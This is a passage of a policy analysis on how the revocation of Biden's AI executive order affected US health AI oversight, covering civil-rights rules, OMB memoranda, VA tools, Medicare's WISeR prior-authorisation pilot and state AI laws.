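Some ways of correcting an algorithm would treat patients differently by race. For example, a hospital could lower the cut-off for Black patients or reserve places for them. Obermeyer and colleagues instead changed what the model predicted and applied the same score and cut-off to everyone. The effects test permitted that remedy, so HHS's objection is weaker for clinical algorithms than for student admissions. But a hospital needs to know its patients' race to find racial bias in an algorithm, and it may decide not to look for bias if it fears being accused of racial sorting.

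The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* warns of "a profound enforcement gap". The concern for algorithms is that they rarely need race as an input to produce a racial disparity. Health care cost produced one in the Obermeyer study, and postcodes or records of missed appointments could do the same elsewhere. Removing the race field does not necessarily remove the information either. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that models could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99. Nobody has measured how much algorithmic harm comes from such proxies, but a test that requires proof of intent is badly suited to addressing it.

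HHS says OCR will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent, which could expose a hospital that chose a neutral-looking score as a pretext. But the Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that intent means acting "because of" the effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. A hospital that reads the Obermeyer study and keeps its cost score to save money is acting in spite of the effect, and would probably face no federal penalty under Title VI.

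## Automated decisions in public benefits, insurance and federal hospitals

The federal government runs its own hospitals and pays for much of the care at others. Biden's power was most direct in this area because the users of AI were his own officials. Section 10.1(b) of the order required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, to issue guidance on agencies' own AI. Section 7.2(b)(i) required HHS to publish a plan for the algorithms that states and localities use in HHS benefit programmes. The largest of these programmes is Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which states run day to day under federal rules.

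### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas had already shown how such an algorithm can go wrong. Its Medicaid programme pays for carers who help disabled people at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgement to set their weekly hours of care. The state then switched to a formula that took about 60 facts from the nurse's assessment, sorted the person into a category and assigned the hours set for that category. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

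Nobody could tell her why, and Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas learned the reasons only by suing. The software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. An assessor had also recorded that a man with an amputated foot had no foot problems, because the foot was missing.

A federal judge ordered Arkansas to explain its cuts properly. In May 2018, a state judge in a separate case stopped the state from using the formula because officials had adopted it without adequate public notice and comment. Neither ruling depended on a law about algorithms. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it ends welfare payments, and Medicaid regulations require written reasons and a chance to appeal when a state cuts services.

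### The HHS benefits plan

Biden asked HHS for a plan to promote notice to recipients when a system was in use, regular evaluation to detect unjust denials, discretion for expert staff, and appeals to human reviewers. The request covered "automated or algorithmic systems", so nobody had to decide whether a formula like the one in Arkansas was AI.

HHS published the plan on 29 April 2024, two days after the deadline. It explained how OMB's new risk categories would apply to benefits, collected the existing rules and listed subjects on which HHS might issue guidance later. The new practices were only recommendations for state agencies, which still had to obey the Medicaid rules on notice and hearings. HHS does not appear to have issued that guidance before Trump revoked the order.

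The recommendation on evaluation would have added the most in Arkansas. An appeal corrects only the hours of the person who files it. A hearing officer who can check only whether the nurse entered the answers correctly will uphold the formula's errors. Running the formula on the files of a few hundred people with cerebral palsy and comparing its hours with nurses' decisions could have exposed the fault before anyone lost care.

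### Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI

OMB memorandum M-24-10, issued on 28 March 2024, bound federal agencies, including HHS and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs about 170 medical centres. It also covered AI that contractors used on an agency's behalf, but not software used by private hospitals that merely bill Medicare.

A tool was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output could significantly affect human life or well-being, critical infrastructure or certain other interests. Many medical tools were both. OMB listed uses that agencies had to presume were covered, including diagnosis, treatment decisions, suicide-risk scores and the allocation of care under public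 insurance.

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices or stop using the tool, unless they obtained an extension or waiver. They had to assess the tool's likely effects, test it in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team evaluate it, and monitor it in use. For rights-impacting tools, agencies had further duties on discrimination, notice and appeals.

VA had far more at stake than most departments, with 227 uses of AI in its 2024 inventory, 145 of which it classified as affecting rights or safety. One was REACH VET, a model that VA has used since 2017 to find the 0.1 per cent of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide, so that staff can contact them. In 2024 the Fuller Project, a news organisation, reported that the model counted being a white man as a risk factor but did not include sexual trauma during military service,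 which is a particular concern for women. VA later released a version that removed race and added military sexual trauma. M-24-10 required checks that could find such a gap, although journalists found this one first.

HHS itself used AI more often in administration and research. But the department includes the Indian Health Service, which runs hospitals, and CMS, which decides what Medicare will pay for, so some of its tools fell under the memorandum.

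### The replacement of April 2025

On 3 April 2025, following Trump's January order on AI, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. The new memorandum merges the two categories into "high-impact" AI and keeps the "principal basis" test. Diagnosis, treatment and care allocation under public insurance are still among the uses presumed to be high-impact.

| Duty | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
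| Test before use | Yes | Yes |
| Assess likely effects | Yes | Yes |
| Independent check | Separate evaluation | Review as part of the impact assessment |
| Monitor in use | Yes, with human review at least once a year | Yes, with periodic human review |
| Train staff and provide human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Discrimination | Assess and mitigate disparities | Assess effects on civil rights; no separate duty to mitigate disparities |
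| Tell a person when AI contributed to an adverse decision | Yes, for rights-impacting AI | No separate duty |
| Human review and appeal | Yes, where practicable | Yes, where appropriate |
| Let people opt out of AI | Yes, where practicable | No |
| Consult outsiders | Affected communities | Users and the public, as appropriate |
| If the agency does not comply | Stop using the tool, with exceptions | Stop using the tool, with exceptions |

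Trump revoked the order, but his officials kept parts of Biden's framework. A suicide-risk model, for example, still needs testing and monitoring. The loss of individual notice matters because a veteran who does not know that a model influenced a decision has little reason to ask a person to review it.

Both memoranda depend heavily on how an agency classifies its tools. If a VA doctor asks a chatbot to summarise a patient's history and then chooses a drug, the department could say that the doctor's judgement was the principal basis for the choice. M-25-21 partly closes this gap by providing that a tool can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision, but it leaves the classification to the agency.

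### HHS and Veterans Affairs in 2026

In its December 2025 AI strategy, HHS committed to meeting the April 2026 deadline for high-impact tools. Neither HHS nor VA appears to have published a full account of the tests and assessments it had completed for each tool by then. Both publish inventories, but the entries contain the agency's own description of its compliance, not the test results.

The best outside evidence on VA is a January 2026 warning from its inspector general that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from the generative AI chat tools it had approved for clinical use. The officials responsible had not coordinated with VA's patient safety centre. The warning came less than three months before the deadline, which left VA time to correct the problem, and the lack of a process does not prove that patients were harmed. But both memoranda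 required monitoring, which VA could hardly have done without a system for recording risks.

### Medicare Advantage plans

About half of people on Medicare choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount to cover their care. An insurer that refuses care keeps more of the payment. Many plans require prior authorisation, meaning the doctor must ask the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it.

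CMS limited these refusals in an April 2023 rule that applied to coverage from January 2024. Plans must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. They may write their own only where Medicare's are not fully established, and must then publish the criteria and the evidence for them. Decisions on medical necessity must consider the patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before a plan refuses care as unnecessary, a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review the case.

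In February 2024 CMS told insurers how this applied to software. An algorithm may assist a decision but may not replace the assessment of the individual patient. For example, if software predicts that people with a certain kind of hip fracture need 16 days in a nursing home, the insurer cannot stop paying on day 17 based on the prediction alone. Somebody has to reassess the patient, who may still be unable to climb the stairs at home.

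CMS based the rule on the Medicare statute, and the 2024 statement interpreted the rule. Neither relied on Biden's order for authority, so its revocation did not affect them. CMS proposed further AI provisions for these plans in November 2024 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

### WISeR and how its vendors earn money

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, says the pilot could affect 6.4 million people. It started with 13 services that CMS considers prone to misuse, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and some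 knee procedures.

A technology company in each state uses AI to help review the requests. A doctor can treat the patient without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. CMS's terms for the pilot require these companies to have a clinician review refusals. The 2023 rule does not govern the companies because it binds Medicare Advantage plans.

Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company earns money for each request it correctly refuses and nothing for an approval. To calculate the payment, CMS starts from the average regional cost of the service, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. The rate can be as high as 20 per cent of the savings, according to Terzo. If the average cost is $1,000, the company would receive up to $200 before the discount and the adjustment.

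CMS has tried to offset the incentive for companies in the pilot to refuse coverage. It pays a company only once per patient for a given service, and the company bears the cost of every resubmission. The company loses its payment if it reverses the refusal or the patient wins an appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or expel a company from the pilot.

Losing payment after a reversal only partly deters wrongful refusals. In the example, if half of the wrongly refused patients got the decision reversed, the company would still expect to earn up to $100 per wrongful refusal, less its costs. It earns most when patients and doctors give up. Deterrence therefore depends mainly on audits, but the usual penalty is small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained CMS's guide to the quality scores and reports that a low score cuts a company's payment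 by only 5 to 10 per cent.

### What the released records contain

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. It published about 1,000 pages in September and, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced, more than 800 further pages on 27 October. The October release includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies in the first three months. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, quotes from them:

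| State | Company | What CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days |
| Arizona | Zyter | No decision letters sent to providers or patients |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline |
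| Texas | Cohere Health | No letter in the release |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | No letter in the release |

The companies were supposed to decide within 72 hours. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* warned that missing this deadline would lead to corrective action. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and told CMS that it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed a short start-up period and technical faults that it said had not affected clinical review. The release contains no written reply from Virtix or Innovaccer.

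Most of these failures are administrative, and a company can have them without using AI. According to EFF, Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not fully tested and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Automatic approval protected patients from wrongful refusals, at Medicare's expense, but Ohio providers still complained in March that patients in pain were waiting weeks for an answer.

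CMS's question about denial patterns at Virtix is more serious. EFF found in a status report that the company refused more requests than it approved in its first three months. A high refusal rate could mean that many requests were poor, as CMS suspected when it chose these services, or that the reviews were poor. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* attributes most refusals to incomplete paperwork and reports that its average decision time fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days by the eleventh week. CMS sent its letter about blank notices and denial patterns at around the same time, so it still had doubts about quality despite the faster decisions.

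Hospitals in Washington state reported refusals that did not fit the clinical criteria and lacked clear reasons, according to Sen. Cantwell's office. In an April survey of 16 of them, procedures that had once taken about two weeks to complete needed four to eight weeks for approval alone. The survey was small, and hospitals have a financial interest because they lose income when Medicare refuses a claim, but their complaint about unclear reasons matches what CMS told Virtix.

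CMS had not answered *Newsweek*'s request for comment on the letters when Hanson published. Its standing reply to critics, which predates the October release, is that the pilot does not change what Medicare covers or patients' appeal rights. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) quotes CMS's assurance that "appropriately licensed clinicians" determine every recommendation not to pay. The letters partly support CMS, since they show that officials found faults within weeks and demanded fixes.

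M-25-21 ought to apply as well, because OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes AI that helps allocate care under public insurance on behalf of a federal agency. CMS should therefore have tests and an impact assessment for each company's system. EFF asked for any tests of accuracy, bias or invented output, but its index of the released records lists none. CMS is still releasing documents, so such tests may yet appear.

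The pilot's future is uncertain. In May 2026 GAO concluded that the notice creating WISeR was a rule, which CMS should have submitted to Congress. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR going expires on 11 December 2026.

### How often clinicians overrule the software

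The index does not include the number of cases in which a clinician disagreed with the AI. In a letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), House members asked CMS how many refusals had been overturned after a doctor discussed the case with a company's reviewer, and complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data.

The one widely quoted figure, from Texas, was public before the October release. According to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, Cohere approved about 62 per cent of requests on first submission and 84 per cent after physician review. Of every 38 requests not approved at first, 22 (58 per cent) were eventually approved. Nonalgorithmic describes this as reviewers reversing more than half of what the machine did not approve.

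"Reversing" is probably the wrong word, because Virtix Health says that AI in the pilot can approve a request but cannot refuse one, so a case that the software passes to a doctor is still undecided. Some of the increase may also have come from doctors who supplied missing documents. The figure does not measure how often the AI was wrong, but it does show why the physicians' work matters. If they had signed a refusal whenever the software failed to approve, up to 22 of every 100 requests would have been refused when Medicare should have paid.

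### More than a signature

Organizations can easily meet a requirement for human review without reviewing cases carefully. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a private insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a patient's notes. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests.

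The simplest check is whether clinicians have enough time to do the reviews. Suppose a company's software leaves them 1,000 requests a week, and each takes 15 minutes to review. That is 250 hours of work, enough for more than six full-time reviewers. If the company employs only two, CMS can tell without opening any files that the requests are not all being properly reviewed.

Reviewers also need the freedom to disagree with the software. *STAT* reported in November 2023 that managers at naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company that used software to predict nursing-home stays, told staff to keep actual stays within 1 per cent of the prediction. UnitedHealth has said that the tool did not make coverage decisions. Even so, an employee who risks her job by departing from a prediction cannot realistically correct it, however well qualified she is. According to The Dispute Index, EFF raises the same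 concerns about reviewers' time and authority in WISeR.

The reviewer should know the relevant field of medicine and read the patient's full record before seeing any concerns the software flagged. The reviewer should also write down which coverage criterion the patient fails and what evidence would change the decision. A denial letter without these details, like those CMS complained about in Washington, leaves the patient largely guessing what to argue on appeal and gives an auditor no evidence that anyone considered the case.

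Even all of this would not show whether reviewers defer to the software without realising it. If they agree with it 95 per cent of the time, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may be deferring to it. CMS could test this by randomly dividing 800 requests that the software had declined to approve into two equal groups. Reviewers would see the software's assessment for the first group and only the medical record for the second. If they refused 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, seeing the assessment would be raising the refusal rate by about 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7. A panel of independent specialists could then judge which group's decisions were more often right. CMS already audits the companies and sets the terms of their pay, so it could require the experiment without a new statute.

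## What the revocation ended and what it left in force

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked Biden's AI order along with many of his other orders and memoranda. Trump put the total at 78 in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. In the opening section of the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), Trump criticises diversity programmes and border policy but does not mention AI.

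A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order by signing another, without giving notice, taking comments or asking Congress. Trump did report this revocation to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, in a letter published as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). He wrote it under two emergency-powers statutes because Biden had relied on a declared cyber emergency for the order's provisions on foreign customers of cloud computing firms.

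Revocation ends an instruction from that day on, but it does not undo what officials have already done under powers that Congress gave them. If the Secretary of HHS sets up a task force and the president then cancels the instruction to create it, the task force still exists. The Secretary may then dissolve it, and nobody has to finish its work.

### The second order

Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, covered the actions agencies had already taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). It directed three White House advisers (on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security) to review all of those actions and identify any that conflicted with a policy of American dominance in AI. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind the conflicting actions, or propose to do so. If they could not finish this immediately, they had to grant every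 exemption the law allowed until they did. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

The review covered actions taken "pursuant to" Biden's order, and a lawyer could argue that this excluded both the model cards and the nondiscrimination rule on clinical algorithms. HHS had proposed both before Biden signed the order and had based each on its own statute. The exclusion would have made little practical difference, since an agency may propose to change any of its rules. ONC linked its final rule repealing the cards to two of Trump's general orders, on deregulation and on barriers to competition, so the cards might well have been a target even if Biden had never issued an order on AI.

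Trump also told agencies to act "consistent with applicable law", a standard phrase in executive orders. It matters here because the law makes some instruments much harder to undo than others.

### Why the plans went first

OMB replaced its memorandum on agencies' use of AI on 3 April 2025, 73 days after the revocation and ten days past Trump's deadline. HHS could drop its strategic plan without any procedure because the plan was not binding. The model card requirement will remain in force until its repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, more than 23 months after the revocation.

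ONC needed that long partly because courts can review its reasons. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Reagan administration had rescinded a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The Supreme Court rejected the rescission because officials had not explained why they did not simply require airbags. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the court added that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, with more detail if it now contradicts its own earlier findings of fact. The agency does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one.

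Anyone suing over the cards would probably start with the savings that ONC forecast in 2023 and no longer expects. ONC addressed that forecast in its proposal, so a court would have ONC's response to review, which makes the repeal harder to overturn.

Congress could also cancel the repeal under the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities in both chambers overturn a recent rule. GAO treated the repeal as part of a major rule, which it received on 28 October 2026. That was so late in the session that the next Congress will almost certainly get a new period to vote. Democrats will control the House from January, but Trump could veto any resolution to cancel the rule, so the repeal will probably stand.

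Rulemaking can also be quick where the law does not require public comment, as when HHS changed its Title VI regulations in July 2026.

### The health instruments in December 2026

| Instrument | Legal basis | Status | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS's tasks under the order | President's authority over agencies | Ended | 20 January 2025 |
| Reports on large models | Defense Production Act | Ended without a final rule | 20 January 2025 |
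| OMB memorandum M-24-10 | OMB's authority over agencies | Replaced by M-25-21 | 3 April 2025 |
| HHS plan on algorithms in benefits | The order; advice only | Outdated, since it relied on M-24-10 | 3 April 2025 |
| HHS strategic plan for AI | The order; advice only | Replaced in practice | 4 December 2025 |
| DNA screening framework | Terms of federal research grants | Replaced by a stricter policy | 5 November 2026 |
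| Model cards | HITECH Act and Cures Act | In force until the repeal takes effect | 28 December 2026 |
| Nondiscrimination duties for clinical tools | Affordable Care Act | Apparently in force | None |
| OCR's letter on those duties | Affordable Care Act; advice only | Possibly withdrawn | 26 January 2026 |
| Effects test for race | Civil Rights Act, Title VI | Deleted | 23 July 2026 |
| FDA guidance on planned device updates | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Final | Reissued August 2025 |
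| FDA guidance on decision support | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Final, in a looser version | January 2026 |
| FDA drafts on AI devices and drug development | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Apparently still drafts | None |
| Limits on refusals by Medicare Advantage plans | Social Security Act | In force | None |

The revocation itself ended only the first two items. Officials made each of the other changes through a separate action. The first row includes the AI safety programme. Hospitals can still report errors in confidence to Patient Safety Organizations under the 2005 statute, but HHS no longer has to add anything for AI to that system.

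### A policy of adoption

Trump's second order also called for an action plan within 180 days. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, a day late. According to the plan, slow adoption limits the benefits of AI more than any lack of good models does, and health care is especially slow to adopt it. It attributes the slowness to distrust or poor understanding of the technology, complex regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governance and for reducing risk. Its proposed remedies include places to test AI under relaxed rules and an effort led by NIST to develop national standards for AI in health care.

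Health care may not have lagged behind the rest of the economy in adopting AI. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), kept by a law and consulting firm, cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which 22 per cent of health care businesses had adopted specialised AI tools by 2025. That was ten times the 2023 level and more than twice the rate in the economy as a whole. Menlo invests in AI companies, however, and so has an interest in showing rapid growth.

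HHS then released its own AI strategy on 4 December 2025. Much of it concerns the department's internal systems, staff and research. ASPE, the department's policy research office, describes the strategy's clinical aims as treating health conditions with AI-enabled tools and promoting AI for clinical decisions and early warning. Biden had asked HHS to work out how to judge whether a tool such as a sepsis alert, which fits both aims, was good enough. The new strategy puts more weight on getting hospitals to use such tools.

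### What HHS asked and what it heard

On 23 December 2025, HHS published a request for information in the Federal Register asking the public how the department could speed up the use of AI in clinical care through regulation, payment, and research and development. Comments were due by 23 February 2026.

Some of the barriers people described had little to do with regulation. At a discussion held by the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the government, clinicians mentioned unreliable data, too little training and costs that insurers would not fully reimburse, according to the office's *Advocacy comments on HHS RFI to increase AI adoption* (2026). The office added that when a tool is not regulated as a medical device, health systems struggle to determine who is liable and accountable for it. It thought the absence of FDA review might speed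 up innovation but also saw a drawback.

HHS summarised the responses at an online event on 25 June 2026. In the transcript, HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026), Arman Sharma of the Secretary's office names three needs:

- coordination, so that HHS's agencies do not pull in different directions;
- help with putting AI into practice and governing it, in small clinics as well as large hospitals;
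- evaluation and benchmarking, because people look to government for a signal of which clinical products are good.

Olsen (2026) reported the same three in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*. The blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) criticised the event as a tour of projects already under way rather than a proper account of the comments. The organisers had also left out payment, which clinicians had named as a barrier. By late July, Manatt Health had found no proposed rule or other action resulting from the request.

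### Payment and the "better than today" standard

The administration next turned to payment. By September, clinical AI had become a top strategic priority at CMS, according to *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions* (Landi, 2026). In November, CMS issued an eight-page roadmap. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes it as part of the administration's most concrete steps yet toward insurance coverage for AI as a form of care. CMS would start with lower-risk uses and allow AI more autonomy as evidence accumulates, but the roadmap does not propose requiring anyone to adopt AI.

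The roadmap builds on ACCESS, a ten-year voluntary pilot that began on 5 July 2026 with more than 150 organisations. It pays them for results in managing long-term illness, but no more than $180 to $360 per patient per year, according to Manatt Health. If a nurse costs $60 an hour, $180 covers three hours of nursing time a year. Participants will have to automate most of the work, so CMS can encourage AI through its payment rates without mentioning AI in a rule.

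The FDA has also allowed AI products more autonomy. In late June, UpDoc announced that the agency had cleared a product that uses a large language model to talk to patients between appointments and adjust their doses within limits set by their clinician. If UpDoc's description is right, The Medical Futurist was either mistaken or counted differently when it found no authorised generative AI device in September.

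In its roadmap, CMS says clinical AI should be "better than today", which is more definite than the "appropriate levels of quality" in Biden's order because it gives something to compare a tool with. But today's care varies from place to place. If an AI eye test missed 15 per cent of diabetic eye disease and a specialist missed 5 per cent, the AI would be a clear improvement in a county with no specialist, where most patients go untested, but worse in a city where patients already see one. CMS would have to decide which of these levels of care to use as the baseline.

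The evidence HHS presented in June has the same problem. Officials described a study in which an AI coach for people with prediabetes did no worse than a human coach. That result may be more than enough to count as "better" for patients who would otherwise have had no coach, but not for those who would have had a human one.

CMS acknowledges risks such as invented output and biased algorithms, but says officials should weigh them against the delays, uneven quality and avoidable errors of existing care. That is fair, since patients also come to harm while they wait for a doctor. But the comparison requires each hospital to have measurements of both the risks of AI and the failings of its existing care, and many hospitals have never made them for their own predictive models.

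### State laws

Congress had still passed no significant law on AI in health care by May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), but states had passed dozens. They began passing these laws while Biden's order was in force, so its revocation did not start the trend. In September 2024, for example, California required a qualified clinician to make an insurer's decisions about medical necessity and required providers to label many of the messages that generative AI writes to patients.

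In 2025, 21 states enacted 34 laws on health AI, according to Manatt's *2025 AI Policy and Health Care Priorities In Review*. By late July 2026 another 33 had followed in 22 states, out of more than 280 bills. Most fall into a few groups:

- Chatbots. Eleven states passed twelve laws, most of which require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human and to respond properly to signs of self-harm.
- Insurers. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota barred them from refusing care on the strength of AI alone.
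- Therapy. Colorado and Maine allow therapists to use AI for support work but not to let it treat clients by itself.
- Notice. Louisiana and Rhode Island require providers to tell patients when AI records or documents a visit.

California added three laws affecting health care at the end of September, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

States generally cannot apply their insurance rules to Medicare Advantage, or to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, so the insurer laws leave out a large share of patients. None of the groups of laws above would replace the model cards. The closest is Colorado's new AI law, which requires developers to document a tool's intended uses, limitations and known risks, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. But Manatt Health reports a broad exemption for health providers covered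 by the HIPAA privacy law and for their business associates, a term that normally includes record software vendors.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. He also directed the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of burdensome state AI laws by 11 March 2026, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Commerce had not published its evaluation by late July.

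The limits on Biden's order also apply to Trump's. A president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order, because only the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a valid federal rule overrides state law. Trump therefore has to persuade a court or Congress to override state AI laws. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a budget bill of a ban on enforcing those laws.

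The task force has acted once, against Colorado's original 2024 law, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, including in health care. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined on 24 April, arguing that the law would force developers to take account of race and sex. A federal court paused enforcement three days later. Under this pressure, Colorado narrowed the law before any court had ruled on the merits. The replacement, which the governor signed on 14 May, dropped the duty of reasonable care and the required impact assessments.

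On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission tried another approach, seeking comments on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's main attempts in the past year has been a statute.

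The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, called for a version that would let states keep stricter laws. Even the original wording would leave most health laws alone, because it protects rules for those who use AI, such as therapists and insurers. Its effect on chatbot companies is less clear because they both develop and operate AI.

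### Did the order burden innovation?

The order's health provisions addressed only the Secretary of HHS, so a company that sold sepsis alerts to private hospitals still had no duty under the order on the day Trump revoked it. Trump described Biden's AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation", and Sharma told the June audience that the president had removed barriers his predecessor imposed, but it is hard to find any that applied to private health firms.

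The order did reach some private organisations by other routes. Developers of very large models had to report to Commerce, and some makers of biology models probably did too. Researchers with federal grants had to buy DNA from suppliers that screened their orders, and companies that sold AI to federal hospitals had to help those hospitals meet OMB's requirements. Where figures exist, the costs were small. Commerce expected its permanent reporting rule to take all developers together 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $1 million a year even at $200 an hour.

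The tenfold growth in Menlo's survey also spans the whole period the order was in force. Adoption might have grown faster without the order, but if the order had seriously slowed it, there should be some sign of that.

A better argument for revocation is that it removed the prospect of new burdens. Biden had told HHS to prepare strategies on quality and drug development, and a strategic plan for health AI with policies "possibly including regulatory action". An investor in 2024 could reasonably have expected new duties within a few years and put money elsewhere. A start-up would have feared those duties more than a large vendor with its own compliance staff. The argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect, and state laws have since created similar uncertainty.

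Revoking the order ended neither the model card requirement nor the nondiscrimination rule, although firms had real complaints about the model cards and could have had them about the rule.

### Did its removal leave gaps?

Critics can point to gaps in federal requirements. After 28 December, a record vendor will no longer have to disclose how it tested a predictive tool. Nonalgorithmic notes that no federal rule will then require the developer to monitor the tool in use. The FDA can still require this for some devices. The blog argues that responsibility for checking these tools has moved to health systems that may not be ready for it. Liability is also unsettled. State legislators introduced about 20 bills on harm from AI in the first seven months of 2026 and passed none.

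Most of these gaps existed before the order was revoked on 20 January 2025. HHS had never published an assurance standard or built a working register of AI errors, and the cards survived the revocation. The critics have a stronger case about the work still to come. Biden's order had given HHS tasks that it had not finished, and the White House could ask about them. The Secretary may still evaluate clinical AI under existing statutes, but without the order no one has directed him to do so.

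Demand for that work has continued since the order was revoked. The Action Plan listed a lack of risk standards among the causes of slow adoption, and in June 2026 HHS reported that people wanted help judging which tools were good. In October 2023, Biden had asked the department for a policy on that question.

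## How much the order changed health AI

HHS and its agencies did a good deal of work on AI while Biden's order was in force, but the order did not necessarily cause all of it. The order's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and the second can only be inferred.

People who credit the order with changing health AI may mean that agencies completed the tasks Biden set, that the rules changed, or that developers and hospitals began to behave differently. In each case the argument needs the same three premises:

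1. The change came after 30 October 2023.
2. Without the order it would not have happened, or would have come later or in a weaker form.
3. It reached practice, meaning that somebody built, bought, tested or used a tool differently.

The completed tasks easily meet the first two premises. HHS had little reason to publish a plan on algorithms in public benefits in April 2024 except that Biden had asked for one. But publishing a plan may not change anyone's care. The rules applied to software firms and hospitals, but most of the work on them came before the order. Hospitals reported more testing of their AI after the order, but it is hard to establish why.

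### Counting the tasks

The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year* (2024) reports that agencies completed on schedule all of the more than one hundred actions due in the order's first year. White House officials had made similar announcements at earlier deadlines.

Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI checked the earlier announcements. In a public tracker, they divided the order into 150 requirements and marked one as implemented only if they found enough evidence apart from the White House's own statement. They could confirm 11 of the 21 tasks claimed at 90 days and 49 of the 69 claimed at 180 days, according to *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. The others may still have been finished, since an agency can send the president a report without publishing it.

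Congress's auditor, GAO, was more positive. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that agencies had fully carried out all 13 requirements it examined. But GAO had chosen tasks with clear deliverables that concerned management and hiring across the government. The sample included no health tasks and none of the vaguest parts of the order.

HHS had eight tasks if the task force and its strategic plan count separately:

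| Task | Due | What HHS did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Task Force | 28 January 2024 | Set it up by early 2024 | Done |
| Strategic plan | A year after the task force began | Published it on 10 January 2025 | Done, probably late |
| Quality and assurance strategy | 27 April 2024 | Reported it complete | Apparently never published |
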